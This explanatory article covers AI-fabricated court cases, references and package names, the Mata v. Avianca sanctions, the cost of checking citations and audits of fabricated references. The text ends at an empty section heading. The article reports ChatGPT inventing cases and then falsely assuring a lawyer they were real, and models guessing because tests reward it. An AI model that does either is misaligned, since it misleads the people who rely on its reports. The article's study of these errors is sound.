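# Why cheaply verifiable AI errors still reach consequential decisions

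## Fabricated references, cases and package names, and the path from draft to decision

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes cite court cases, papers, quotations and software packages that do not exist. Such a *fabricated item* is usually easy to expose, because a search of the right database finds no trace of it. Yet fabricated items still appear in court filings, papers and code, often after a professional has signed the work. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in a New York federal court that ended in June 2023 with fines for the plaintiff's lawyers.

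### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyers wanted precedents holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. Judge P. Kevin Castel described how they got them in his sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*.

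Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts. His firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two big legal databases, and its subscription to another, Fastcase, gave limited access to federal cases. So he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a kind of "super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit, and it gave general statements without any cases. It produced cases after he typed requests such as "show me more cases".

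Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, 2023, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. He read the filing for style and grammar but did not open any of the cases it cited, and Castel found no evidence that he had asked Schwartz anything about the research.

Within two weeks, on March 15, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find seven of the decisions and that the few they had found did not support Mata's points. The court also searched for the cases, could not find several of them, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He filed copies or excerpts of all but one. The excerpts of the invented cases had come from ChatGPT too. Mata's lawyers did not admit where the cases came from until May 25, twelve weeks after the original filing.

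Schwartz had searched for the full text of one case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and found nothing. His testimony suggests that he did this before the March filing, though Castel allowed that he might have meant the April one. When Avianca's reply arrived, Schwartz supposed that the case was unpublished or hard to access; he testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

His screenshots show that he also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake", and that it replied that the cases were real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. It is unclear when he asked. His May 25 affidavit strongly suggested that he had sought this reassurance before one of the two filings. In his June 6 declaration, he said the exchange came after the court's May 4 order, when he already suspected the answer would be worthless. Castel treated the shifting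 accounts as evidence of bad faith.

Six of the decisions did not exist. On June 22 Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named on an invented opinion. He based the penalty in good part on what they did after the warnings, writing that the record would look quite different if they had come clean soon after March 15 or the April orders. He also dismissed Mata's suit as too late, so the fabricated cases got into the court's file but did not help Mata win. The lawyers whom Schwartz and the firm hired to defend them also listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief, and had to correct it.

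### How a model produces a reference

A language model learns from a huge body of text which strings of words are likely. When a user asks for a case, a model without a search tool cannot look it up, so it generates text in the form of a citation, with believable parties, a court and numbers in the right range. The training text repeats the citations of famous cases so often that the most likely string is also the correct one. If the case is obscure, or the user's argument needs a case that may not exist, the most likely string may be plausible but wrong.

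*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones in an even mix of the two. Under the paper's assumptions, a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in telling them apart. A model can learn the patterns in spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it cannot work out a birthday it has not learned. For such arbitrary facts, the expected error rate after the first stage of training is at least the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

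The volume and page number of a court decision are much like a birthday in this respect, and so is the title of a thesis. When Kalai and his co-authors asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, without web search, they got three different wrong titles, each with the wrong year.

Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. With a deduction of nine points, a guess that has probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when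 *p* is above 0.9.

Leading models still guess often, though their rates differ widely. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives each model 3,000 factual questions and allows no tools, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting was 59%, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, it was 4%. Astra also had the second-best score for factual knowledge, so a model can score well on knowledge and still often guess when it doesn't have the correct answer. The test covers facts, not citations, so the 59% is not the share of Astra's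 references that are fake.

The figures for references are older. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models, several of them small and cheap, for scholarly references in four fields and checked the results against three bibliographic databases. The share without a good match ranged from 11.4% for the best model to 56.8% for the worst. Those rates are probably a little high, since a web search showed that 8 of 75 unmatched references were real. Every model did worse when the prompt asked for recent work than when it asked for foundational work, which fits the account above that training text mentions the classics more often. No model gave references when the prompts did not ask for them. Similarly, ChatGPT gave Schwartz no cases until he asked for them.

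Search tools help because the model can write from pages it has retrieved, but they do not eliminate fabricated references. When a search finds nothing convincing, a model that has learned to guess may still guess. It can also miscopy an address or a title. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and agents with search. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they probably never existed.

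The two research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, did worse overall than the simpler search models, at 10.7% against 4.8%. The two agents differed widely, at 13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's. Rao and colleagues suspect that agents may blend the patterns of web addresses they have retrieved, but they could not inspect the systems to confirm this. Their main comparison used models from 2024 and 2025, and a dead web address differs from an invented case. Still, the results show that a model with web access can cite a source that does not exist.

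### What there is to look up

A legal citation gives the location of a court decision. "*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" means a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, starting on page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. Westlaw and LexisNexis hold the full text of such decisions, and free websites cover many of them. The simplest test is an *existence check*, which means finding out whether the cited item exists. *Varghese* does not exist. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that no party of that name had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010.

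However, looking up only part of a citation can mislead. Volume 925 is a real book, and page 1339 falls inside a real decision from a different court, *J.D. v. Azar*. The fake *Varghese* opinion also cited a 2008 case called *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. The Supreme Court decided a case of that name, but in 1996 and on another question. Catching these errors requires an *identity check*, which compares the names, court, date and number with the record to see whether they all describe one real thing. Castel also found that some of the cases cited in *Varghese* had correct names and numbers but did not say what the opinion claimed. Only a *support check*, which involves reading the source, exposes that kind of error.

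Scholarly references have the same weak points. An entry in a paper's reference list gives authors, year, title and journal, and often a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the publication's page. Publishers register most scholarly DOIs with Crossref, whose records anyone can search. Models often attach real authors to a title that none of them wrote. In a *chimeric reference*, a model combines parts of several real publications, so each part passes a quick search even though the cited work does not exist. A missing record does not prove that a work is fake, because many old books and theses have no DOI.

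Programmers usually install *packages*, bundles of ready-made code, from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and then call the *functions* inside by name. A model writing code may fabricate one of these names, either for a package that is not in the registry or for a function that a real package does not contain. Programmers can check whether a package exists by searching the registry, and whether a function exists by looking at the package's documentation or code.

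### From draft to decision

A fabricated item does little harm while it stays in a chat. To affect a decision, it has to get past the *submitter* (the person who signs, files, publishes or merges the work), then usually a reviewer or an opponent, and finally the decision-maker.

| Field | Submitter | Reviewer or opponent | Decision-maker | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Lawyer, or a party without one | Opposing lawyer | Judge | Ruling |
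| Research | Author | Peer reviewers | Editor | Publication |
| Medicine | Author of an evidence summary | Outside experts | Guideline panel | Treatment guideline |
| Software | Programmer | Colleague who reads the change | Whoever approves the release | Deployed software |

A "consequential decision" here, as in the last column, is one that other people will act on and that is harder to take back than a draft. Government reports can belong in that column too. The bibliography of *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a large study of non-existent citations, includes an incident in which a prominent US report on children's health contained fake citations.

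In *Mata*, Schwartz and LoDuca missed the invented cases, and Avianca's lawyers caught them. How many fabrications a series of readers catches depends on how much their checks overlap. If three readers each independently check a random half of the citations, one fabricated citation in eight gets past all of them. If all three skip the same half, perhaps because those citations look respectable, one in two gets past, even though the readers have done the same amount of work.

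Discussions of these incidents tend to conflate why the model errs, why nobody checks, and what happens to the people involved. The statistics of training largely explain why the model fabricated *Varghese*, and Rule 11 of the federal court rules, which requires a reasonable inquiry before filing, explains the fine. Neither explains why LoDuca signed without opening a single case. Better models would not remove the puzzle, because a reader cannot tell from a lower error rate which of the remaining citations are false.

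Schwartz said he did not know a chatbot could invent cases, which was at least conceivable in early 2023. But Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, point out that since 2024 the American Bar Association and several state authorities have told lawyers to learn the limits of these tools before using them. Lawyers continued to file fabricated citations. A senior barrister in Australia apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria for citing non-existent judgments in a murder case, and a federal judge in Colorado found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief, some of them to cases that did not exist.

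## What it costs to check a reference, a case or a quotation

Failing to check is puzzling only if checking is quick, and often it is. A search for *Varghese* takes less than a minute, but that is the easiest check, on an item that a good database should contain. Comparing every detail takes longer, and reading the source takes much longer. A search that finds nothing can also create a lot of work, because someone then has to determine whether the item is fake or the database is incomplete.

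### Existence, identity and support

Checking that an American court decision exists takes almost no time. Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, offers a tool that finds the case citations in a block of text and looks them all up. According to the nonprofit's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the database holds 18.1 million citations, and the tool accepts about 50 pages of text at a time and handles 60 citations a minute. A lawyer could check a brief with 50 cases at once, though the tool does not look up statutes or law journals. Checking that a scholarly article exists by pasting its DOI or title into a search box is about as fast.

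An identity check takes longer because someone has to compare the details. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". As with *Varghese*, the volume and page belong to a different case, here *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source. *Citation integrity in the AI era*, a proposal for journals on digestive and liver disease, points out that a genuine and correctly described article may still concern different patients or support only a weaker conclusion than the one it is cited for.

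Checking a quotation requires the full text from the start. The checker opens the source and searches for the words, then tries shorter fragments if nothing comes up, since brackets and ellipses can prevent an exact match. Some misquotations are slight, as in a test item from Liu and colleagues in which a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". But in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, according to a law library blog at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025).

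Nobody seems to have timed people doing these checks, so the figures below are rough estimates for a real item whose text is free online. For a quotation, "existence" means that the words appear in the source, "identity" that the speaker and page are right, and "support" that the passage means the same in context.

| Item | Existence | Identity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court case | 15 seconds | 1 minute | 10 to 30 minutes |
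| Journal reference | 15 seconds | 1 to 2 minutes | 10 to 60 minutes |
| Quotation | 1 to 2 minutes | 1 minute | 5 to 10 minutes |

Fifty journal references take about 13 minutes to check at 15 seconds each, an hour and a quarter at 90 seconds each, and nearly 17 hours at 20 minutes each. An author can therefore confirm in a morning that every reference exists, but reading them all takes about two working days.

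Spot checks save time only when fabrications are common. In *Noland*, any three quotations from the brief would have included a fake. If one reference in 50 is fake, checking three at random finds it 6% of the time. Research papers are usually more like the second example. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers at a leading AI conference, and 92% of those papers had only one or two.

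### When a search finds nothing

A search for a real item usually ends at the first hit, but when there is no hit, it is hard to know when to stop. The critique *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* lists the searches behind each reference it calls invented: the exact title in Google Scholar, then similar titles, then Google, PubMed and Crossref, then the journal's website, and finally whatever the journal printed at the volume and pages given. These searches take perhaps ten minutes for one reference.

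The best evidence on labour comes from Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*. They ran 2.2 million citations from computer science conferences through an automated checker, which could not match 2,530 of them well to a real title. Sixteen research assistants then needed about a month to check each of these by hand at least twice. They found that 1,301 (51.4%) were valid and 490 (19.4%) pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. Only 739 (29.2%) were invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had serious errors in their details.

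If the assistants worked full time, they spent about an hour on each citation, or half an hour per check. Xu and colleagues do not report the assistants' hours, so the true figure may be lower. The estimate also covers only the hardest citations, since the software had already cleared more than 99.8% of all citations.

Some of their examples show what they spent the time on. Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science index, had nothing under "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". After a long search, the team found a real paper by the same two authors with a much longer title. To rule out another reference, they went through the complete proceedings of the conference where it had supposedly appeared.

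Even very large indexes have gaps. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* checked references against Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and, after excluding items that did not look academic, found no match for 2.33%. At that rate, a paper with 50 references has about one with no match. Most unmatched references are probably not fabricated, and the study treats only the increase over the pre-chatbot rate as a sign of fabrication.

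In American law, the gaps are partly due to the price of access. Court opinions are in the public domain, but Liu and colleagues note that the federal courts' system charges by the page and that commercial providers can bill up to $100 per query. Their test set contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup did not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, working as a checker with search tools, wrongly flagged 65.9% of these as fabricated. OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often searched elsewhere after the lookup failed.

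In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a reporter found that CiteCheck AI flagged the cases he had made up but gave the same warning for real cases that had only a Westlaw number. A litigant without a Westlaw subscription has no quick way to tell the two apart.

Checking whether a case exists is easier in Canada than in the United States. Canada has a single free database, CanLII, which covers all its courts and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore say that the check takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues think American courts cannot reasonably assume that checking is so simple.

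The gaps may also matter more as models improve. In the same study, GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had over 500 citations. For one later model, the median was as low as 105. Less famous cases are more useful to a lawyer with an unusual problem, but they are harder to look up.

### The audit that found 17% and then 0.14%

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on language models led to no digital record. He took this as evidence that models were inventing citation details on a large scale. A reader then asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of failures, and İlter went back to his data. In November he replaced the paper with a second version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), which found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 he could check, or 0.14%.

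The first audit had read the citations from PDF files. A PDF stores text for display, and software that extracts it often loses spaces and runs lines together. İlter's program looked for a DOI by its opening digits and then included any letters, dots and slashes that followed, so when the space after a DOI was missing, it included the next words too. For example, one valid DOI ended in "3581340", but the program added ".URLhttps" and further text to it. The DOI system had no record of the result, so the program labelled the citation a hallucination.

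Of the 154 citations that the first audit classified as broken links, 116 had extra text at the end and 33 were missing part of the DOI. Titles without spaces also failed to match their records, and the program counted fragments of tables and captions as references.

For 16 of the 50 papers, the program extracted no citations at all. Those papers held 3,079 references, a third of the total.

For the second version, İlter took the reference lists from the source files used to typeset the papers. This gave him 9,281 references from all 50 papers, which he checked against the DOI system, Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before review. His new program recorded "not found" separately from "not checked", so a database that failed to answer no longer counted against a reference. The program verified 8,645 references automatically. He set aside 269 that were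 web pages, software or similar items, or that he could not check. Another 41 were real works with a faulty identifier. He judged the remaining 326 by hand and found that 13 were fabricated.

He also traced the 939 citations that the first version had flagged as phantoms. Of these, 208 had no corresponding reference in the source files, the new program verified 652 as real, and none of the remaining 79 turned out to be fabricated. The first version was therefore wrong about all 939. It also missed all 13 real fabrications, nine of them in papers from which it had extracted nothing.

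The corrected figure also has weaknesses. İlter prepared the verdicts with help from Anthropic's Claude, no one else checked them independently, and he judged 280 of the 326 without a separate search. Four references remained unresolved, but even if all four were fake, the rate would be only 0.19%, so these doubts are small compared with the correction. It is less clear how far the figure applies elsewhere, because the 50 papers come from one subfield over a few months, and two of them contain 11 of the 13 fabrications.

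### A reference made of real parts

Nine of the 13 were chimeric references. One of them resembles a well-known paper on moral judgements in language models:

| Element | As cited | The real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" | "Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases..." |
| Authors | Schramowski, Ceyda Turan, Nora Andersen | Schramowski, Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen, Rothkopf, Kersting |
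| Journal | *Patterns* | *Nature Machine Intelligence* |
| Year | 2022 | 2022 |
| DOI | Right form and prefix for *Patterns* | Registered to the real article |

The first author, the subject and the year are right, and *Patterns* is a real journal. Two co-authors have the right surnames but the wrong first names, and two more are missing. Someone who knows the field might well recognise the paper and check no further. A search for the exact title would raise doubts, but the searcher would still have to find the real paper and compare it with the reference to learn what was wrong.

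The DOI in a chimeric reference can look right but lead nowhere. In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a fake psychology reference whose DOI starts like others from the same journal but belongs to no publication. Clicking that DOI is enough to show that something is wrong with the reference.

For two of İlter's nine, clicking the link makes matters worse. One survey cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, with the correct arXiv number, but the citation adds "with GPT-4" to the title and lists invented authors. Anyone who follows the number finds a real paper called Self-Refine, which is reassuring, and has to compare the names to catch the error.

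Ansari describes a similar error, in which a working arXiv number leads to a paper with a different title and authors. He rates this "very hard" to detect, because a reader who sees a real paper open may stop checking. That seems too pessimistic, since a glance at the title reveals the mismatch. The Self-Refine case is harder to detect because the titles nearly match.

In İlter's audit, software that compares authors identified only two of the nine chimeric references. Five had titles so altered that the search didn't find the real paper, so the software had no author list to compare. It classed the other two as real papers with a variant title. İlter caught most of the nine by reading the entries.

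### Five tools on 104 references

Automated checking is fast and very cheap. The toolkit in *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) checks a paper in about 15 seconds on an ordinary laptop. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that one large scan with its tool, RefChecker, cost about four cents per paper. The main expense is human labor, because a person has to look at everything the tools flag.

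Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five such tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 in order and 33 problematic.

| Tool | Problems found (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
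| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but wrongly flagged half of the good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problematic references. Problematic references include real works with a wrong DOI or venue as well as fabricated works.

In this test, a flag from Hallucinator was right about half the time (29 of 57). But a third of the test references were problematic, and in ordinary papers fabrications are much rarer. If *p* is the share of references that are fabricated, *h* the share of fabrications that the tool flags, and *f* the share of real references that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

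*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose Hallucinator kept its rates from the test (*h* = 29/33, or 0.88, and *f* = 28/71, or 0.39) on a literature with İlter's fabrication rate of 0.14%. Out of 100,000 references, 140 are fabricated, and the tool flags 123 of them. It also flags about 39,400 of the 99,860 real ones, so about one flag in 320 (0.3%) is right. If a person needs three minutes to check each flag, finding one fabrication takes about 16 hours. For half of the flags to be right, the tool would have to flag no more than about one real reference in 800.

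Badalova and Mayr picked the three documents themselves, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document, so the test cannot establish a general error rate for any tool. HalRef, for instance, is designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences and might do better on those. But The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* also reports a high false-positive rate, in a test where the general-purpose model GPT-5.2 marked nearly half of all legitimate citations as fabricated.

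Larger audits have had far fewer false alarms. GhostCite wrongly flagged fewer than one citation in a thousand, and 29% of its flags were correct. Its checker searched several databases, then the web, and then reread the reference before flagging it. It compared only titles, so it would miss a real title with invented authors. İlter's first automatic pass produced 49 candidates, of which five were fabricated, and classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches.

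Ranking the flags also helps. Naddaf and Quill, working with a company that sells a checking tool, checked by hand the 100 most suspicious of more than 4,000 publications. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65, cleared 22, and could not decide on the other 13.

Hallucinator's flags would also be right far more often for an author checking a list fresh from a chatbot. In Naser's test, 11.4% of the references produced by the best model, working without web search, had no good match. If that were the fabrication rate, more than one in five flags would be right, instead of one in 320. The author also has only one list to check and ought to recognise many of the real papers on it. So the tool could be worth an author's time before submission even if it is a poor way to audit a whole literature.

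### Which errors are cheap to find

An invented case with a normal reporter number is easy to detect, and so is a DOI that leads nowhere or to an unrelated article. For other errors, the effort depends heavily on access to the text. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson say that a database lookup is enough to catch non-existent cases and mismatched names, but that catching misquotations, wrong page numbers and misstated rulings requires the opinion itself.

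Their paper tested how well GPT-5, a model from August 2025, could find planted errors using search tools. It caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated rulings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Page numbers are harder to check than they look because, for many cases, only Westlaw and LexisNexis have the official ones, and a free copy of the opinion may not show them.

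The checking also took a fair amount of work. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, though the median excerpt contained only two citations, and it hit its limit of 30 steps in 29.5% of excerpts. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations. Of the passages GPT-5 flagged, 40.8% contained a planted error. For Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's own coding agent, the figure was 76.1%, but it caught fewer of the planted errors (62.8% against GPT-5's 84.4%).

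Missing items and chimeric references are harder to check than they look. A failed search takes seconds, but showing that a work does not exist can take half an hour, and a chimeric reference with a working link can pass the quick check. Checking whether a source supports the claim it is cited for is more obviously laborious, and few people will do it for every citation in a long document. *Citation integrity in the AI era* suggests that medical editors start with the citations on which patients' treatment depends, such as those behind the timing of a transplant or the choice of a cancer therapy.

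## How often fabricated references and cases get through

Audits of published papers count the fabricated references that authors, reviewers and editors all missed, while the best-known count for courts lists the fabrications that a judge or an opposing lawyer caught. Auditors of papers also know how many references they checked, so they can calculate a rate, but nobody knows how many court filings contain an invented case that went unnoticed.

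### Two estimates for biomedical papers

The largest count of individual fabrications comes from *Fabricated citations*, a letter by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and two colleagues published in the medical journal *The Lancet* in May 2026. *Fabricated citations* calls a reference fabricated if no existing publication has its title. It covers 2.5 million articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. As Badalova and Mayr describe the method, a program looked up each reference's DOI or PubMed number and compared the record it found with the reference. If the two disagreed, the program searched for the title in other databases. A language model then helped screen out false alarms, and people validated results by hand.

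The team could check 97.1 million of the articles' 125.6 million references in this way. It found 4,046 fabricated references, or one in 24,000 of those checked, in 2,810 articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references...*. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were fake. The share of papers with a fabrication grew from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. At the time of the audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected articles.

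*LLM hallucinations in the wild* also covers PubMed Central, along with three archives of preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. It measures the rise in unmatched references since ChatGPT's release and does not identify individual fabrications. The share of cited titles with no match in two large indexes or in Google Scholar was fairly stable until late 2022 and then grew.

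| Archive | Papers examined | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated fabrications that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

These percentages are shares of references, not of papers. If the trends continued through December, the four archives gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total. The study sampled only a tenth of that archive's recent papers, so its figure of 8,140 must be an estimate for the whole archive.

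The increase is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few very bad ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with no match for up to a tenth of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for half or more rose by only 0.1 points.

### Why the two estimates differ thirtyfold

The second study estimates twice as many fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone as the Lancet audit by Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years of articles. The second study's rate of 0.27%, or one reference in 370, is also more than 30 times the rate implied by the audit. In 2025 the audit found fabricated references in one paper in 458. Affected papers averaged 1.4 fabrications over the whole period, and the average paper had about 39 references that the program could check, which works out at roughly one fabricated reference in 12,000,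 or 0.008%.

Most of the gap probably comes from the roughly 28.5 million references (23%) that the Lancet audit excluded because they had no DOI or PubMed number. Publishers often add these identifiers themselves by looking each reference up in a database, so a work that does not exist usually won't get one. The audit therefore excluded the references most likely to be fabricated. To account for the whole gap, about 1.2% of the excluded references would have to be fabricated, which is plausible. Practical Neurology adds that the audit estimated how many of its flags were right but not how many fabrications it missed.

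*LLM hallucinations in the wild* has the opposite weakness, because anything that makes recent references harder to match will inflate its estimate. For example, new papers cite new work that may not be indexed yet, though the Google Scholar search should recover much of it. The study also found more unmatched references in fields and papers with stronger signs of AI writing. This is good but not conclusive evidence, since fields that use AI heavily, such as computer science, also tend to cite very recent work. But slow indexing is a poor explanation for the Lancet fabrications, which also rose most steeply from mid-2024. So the increase is real, even if its exact size is uncertain.

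The hand check by Naddaf and Quill suggests that the Lancet audit's 2025 figure of 0.22% of papers greatly underestimates the total. Although they examined only the 100 most suspicious publications, they confirmed an invalid reference in about 1.5% of all those they screened. The two samples cover different literature, and "invalid" is a looser term than "fabricated", but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole sevenfold gap. The Lancet figure is best read as a minimum, and the true rate for biomedicine is probably closer to 1.5%.

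### Computer science conferences

The audits of computer science papers are smaller, but people checked the flagged references by hand. Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They confirmed 739 invalid citations in 604 papers. On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one invalid citation, compared with 1.61% in 2025.

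Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They looked only at citations that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own venues, and searched for the titles in four databases. This left 4,104 suspicious citations in 2,950 papers. They then checked these by hand, stopping at the first fabrication in each paper, and found that 295 papers, a tenth of those with suspicious citations, contained at least one.

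Of the 295 papers, 20 were from 2024 (0.28% of that year's total) and 275 were from 2025 (2.59%). The share reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last conference of 2025. These are minimum figures because the team did not check citations to journals or books. Two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious citations.

The strictest audit is *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper by Denny, Barbre and colleagues for a conference in February 2027. It covered 113,588 references from 5,225 computing education publications that appeared between 2021 and April 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated only if it contained details they could show to be false, such as a page range where no paper begins. They found 30 such references in 14 papers. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's main American meeting, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3%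 of the papers had at least one.

Of those 30 references, 17 had a real title with invented authors or other false details. One gave the correct title, venue and DOI of a real paper on AI code generation but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it. The other four audits would miss such errors because they accepted any reference whose title matched a real work. If the same proportion held elsewhere, the true totals would be more than twice what those audits reported. But 30 references from one field are weak evidence for that, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* cites earlier estimates that such cases are relatively few.

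| Audit | Share of references | Share of papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 0.004% of those with an identifier | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |
| *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | 0.21% to 1.91% in August 2025, depending on the archive | Up by 2 to 23 percentage points |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.03% | 0.89% in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Not measured | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
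| Denny and colleagues | 0.03% | 2.3% at one conference in 2026 |

The two columns differ so much because a paper with 40 references has 40 chances to include a fake one. Headlines tend to use the share of papers. For someone following up a single citation, the share of references matters more, and it is well below 1% everywhere except SSRN. İlter's corrected 0.14% for surveys of language models is in the same range.

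### References before chatbots

Bad references are much older than chatbots. Xu and colleagues cite early studies that found wrong names, wrong page numbers and some sources that did not exist. They also cite an estimate that authors copied a substantial fraction of their citations from other papers' reference lists without consulting the originals.

Their figure of 0.89% for 2020 to 2024 is a rough baseline, although ChatGPT was available for the last two of those years. The rise from 0.89% to 1.61% accounts for about 45% of the papers affected in 2025. AI's true share could be higher, since chatbots may also have produced some of the invalid citations from 2023 and 2024. But ordinary carelessness probably still explains a good part of the 1.61%.

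Denny and colleagues found no references from 2021 to 2024 that met their stricter test for fabrication. Many references looked odd, but for more ordinary reasons. Of the 828 they examined because the listed authors did not match the publisher's record, 229 were correct in the paper and wrong only in the publisher's data, and another 188 were acceptable variants. Missing co-authors were also common.

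So even before chatbots, authors were failing to look up their references and reviewers were letting the errors through. Nearly every reference then described a real work, so copying one unchecked usually led to a misspelled name or a wrong year, and a reader could still find the paper. A reference copied unchecked from a chatbot may describe a work that doesn't exist.

### What moderators and reviewers remove

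*LLM hallucinations in the wild* also estimates how many fabricated references get past arXiv's moderators. The moderators do not audit reference lists, but they reject papers that look poor in other ways, and these contain more fabrications. By August 2025, 2.2% of references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators accept far more papers than they reject, so 78.8% of the fabricated references still got through.

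Peer review seems to remove even fewer. The study took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central, where 85.3% of the fabrications were still present. This figure may be a little too high, because some unmatched references are real works that the indexes lack, and a good reviewer would leave those in. But it would have to be far too high for journals to be catching most fabrications.

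Fabricated references were markedly less common in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and markedly more common in the bottom tenth. There was no clear trend among the journals in between.

### Charlotin's database of court decisions

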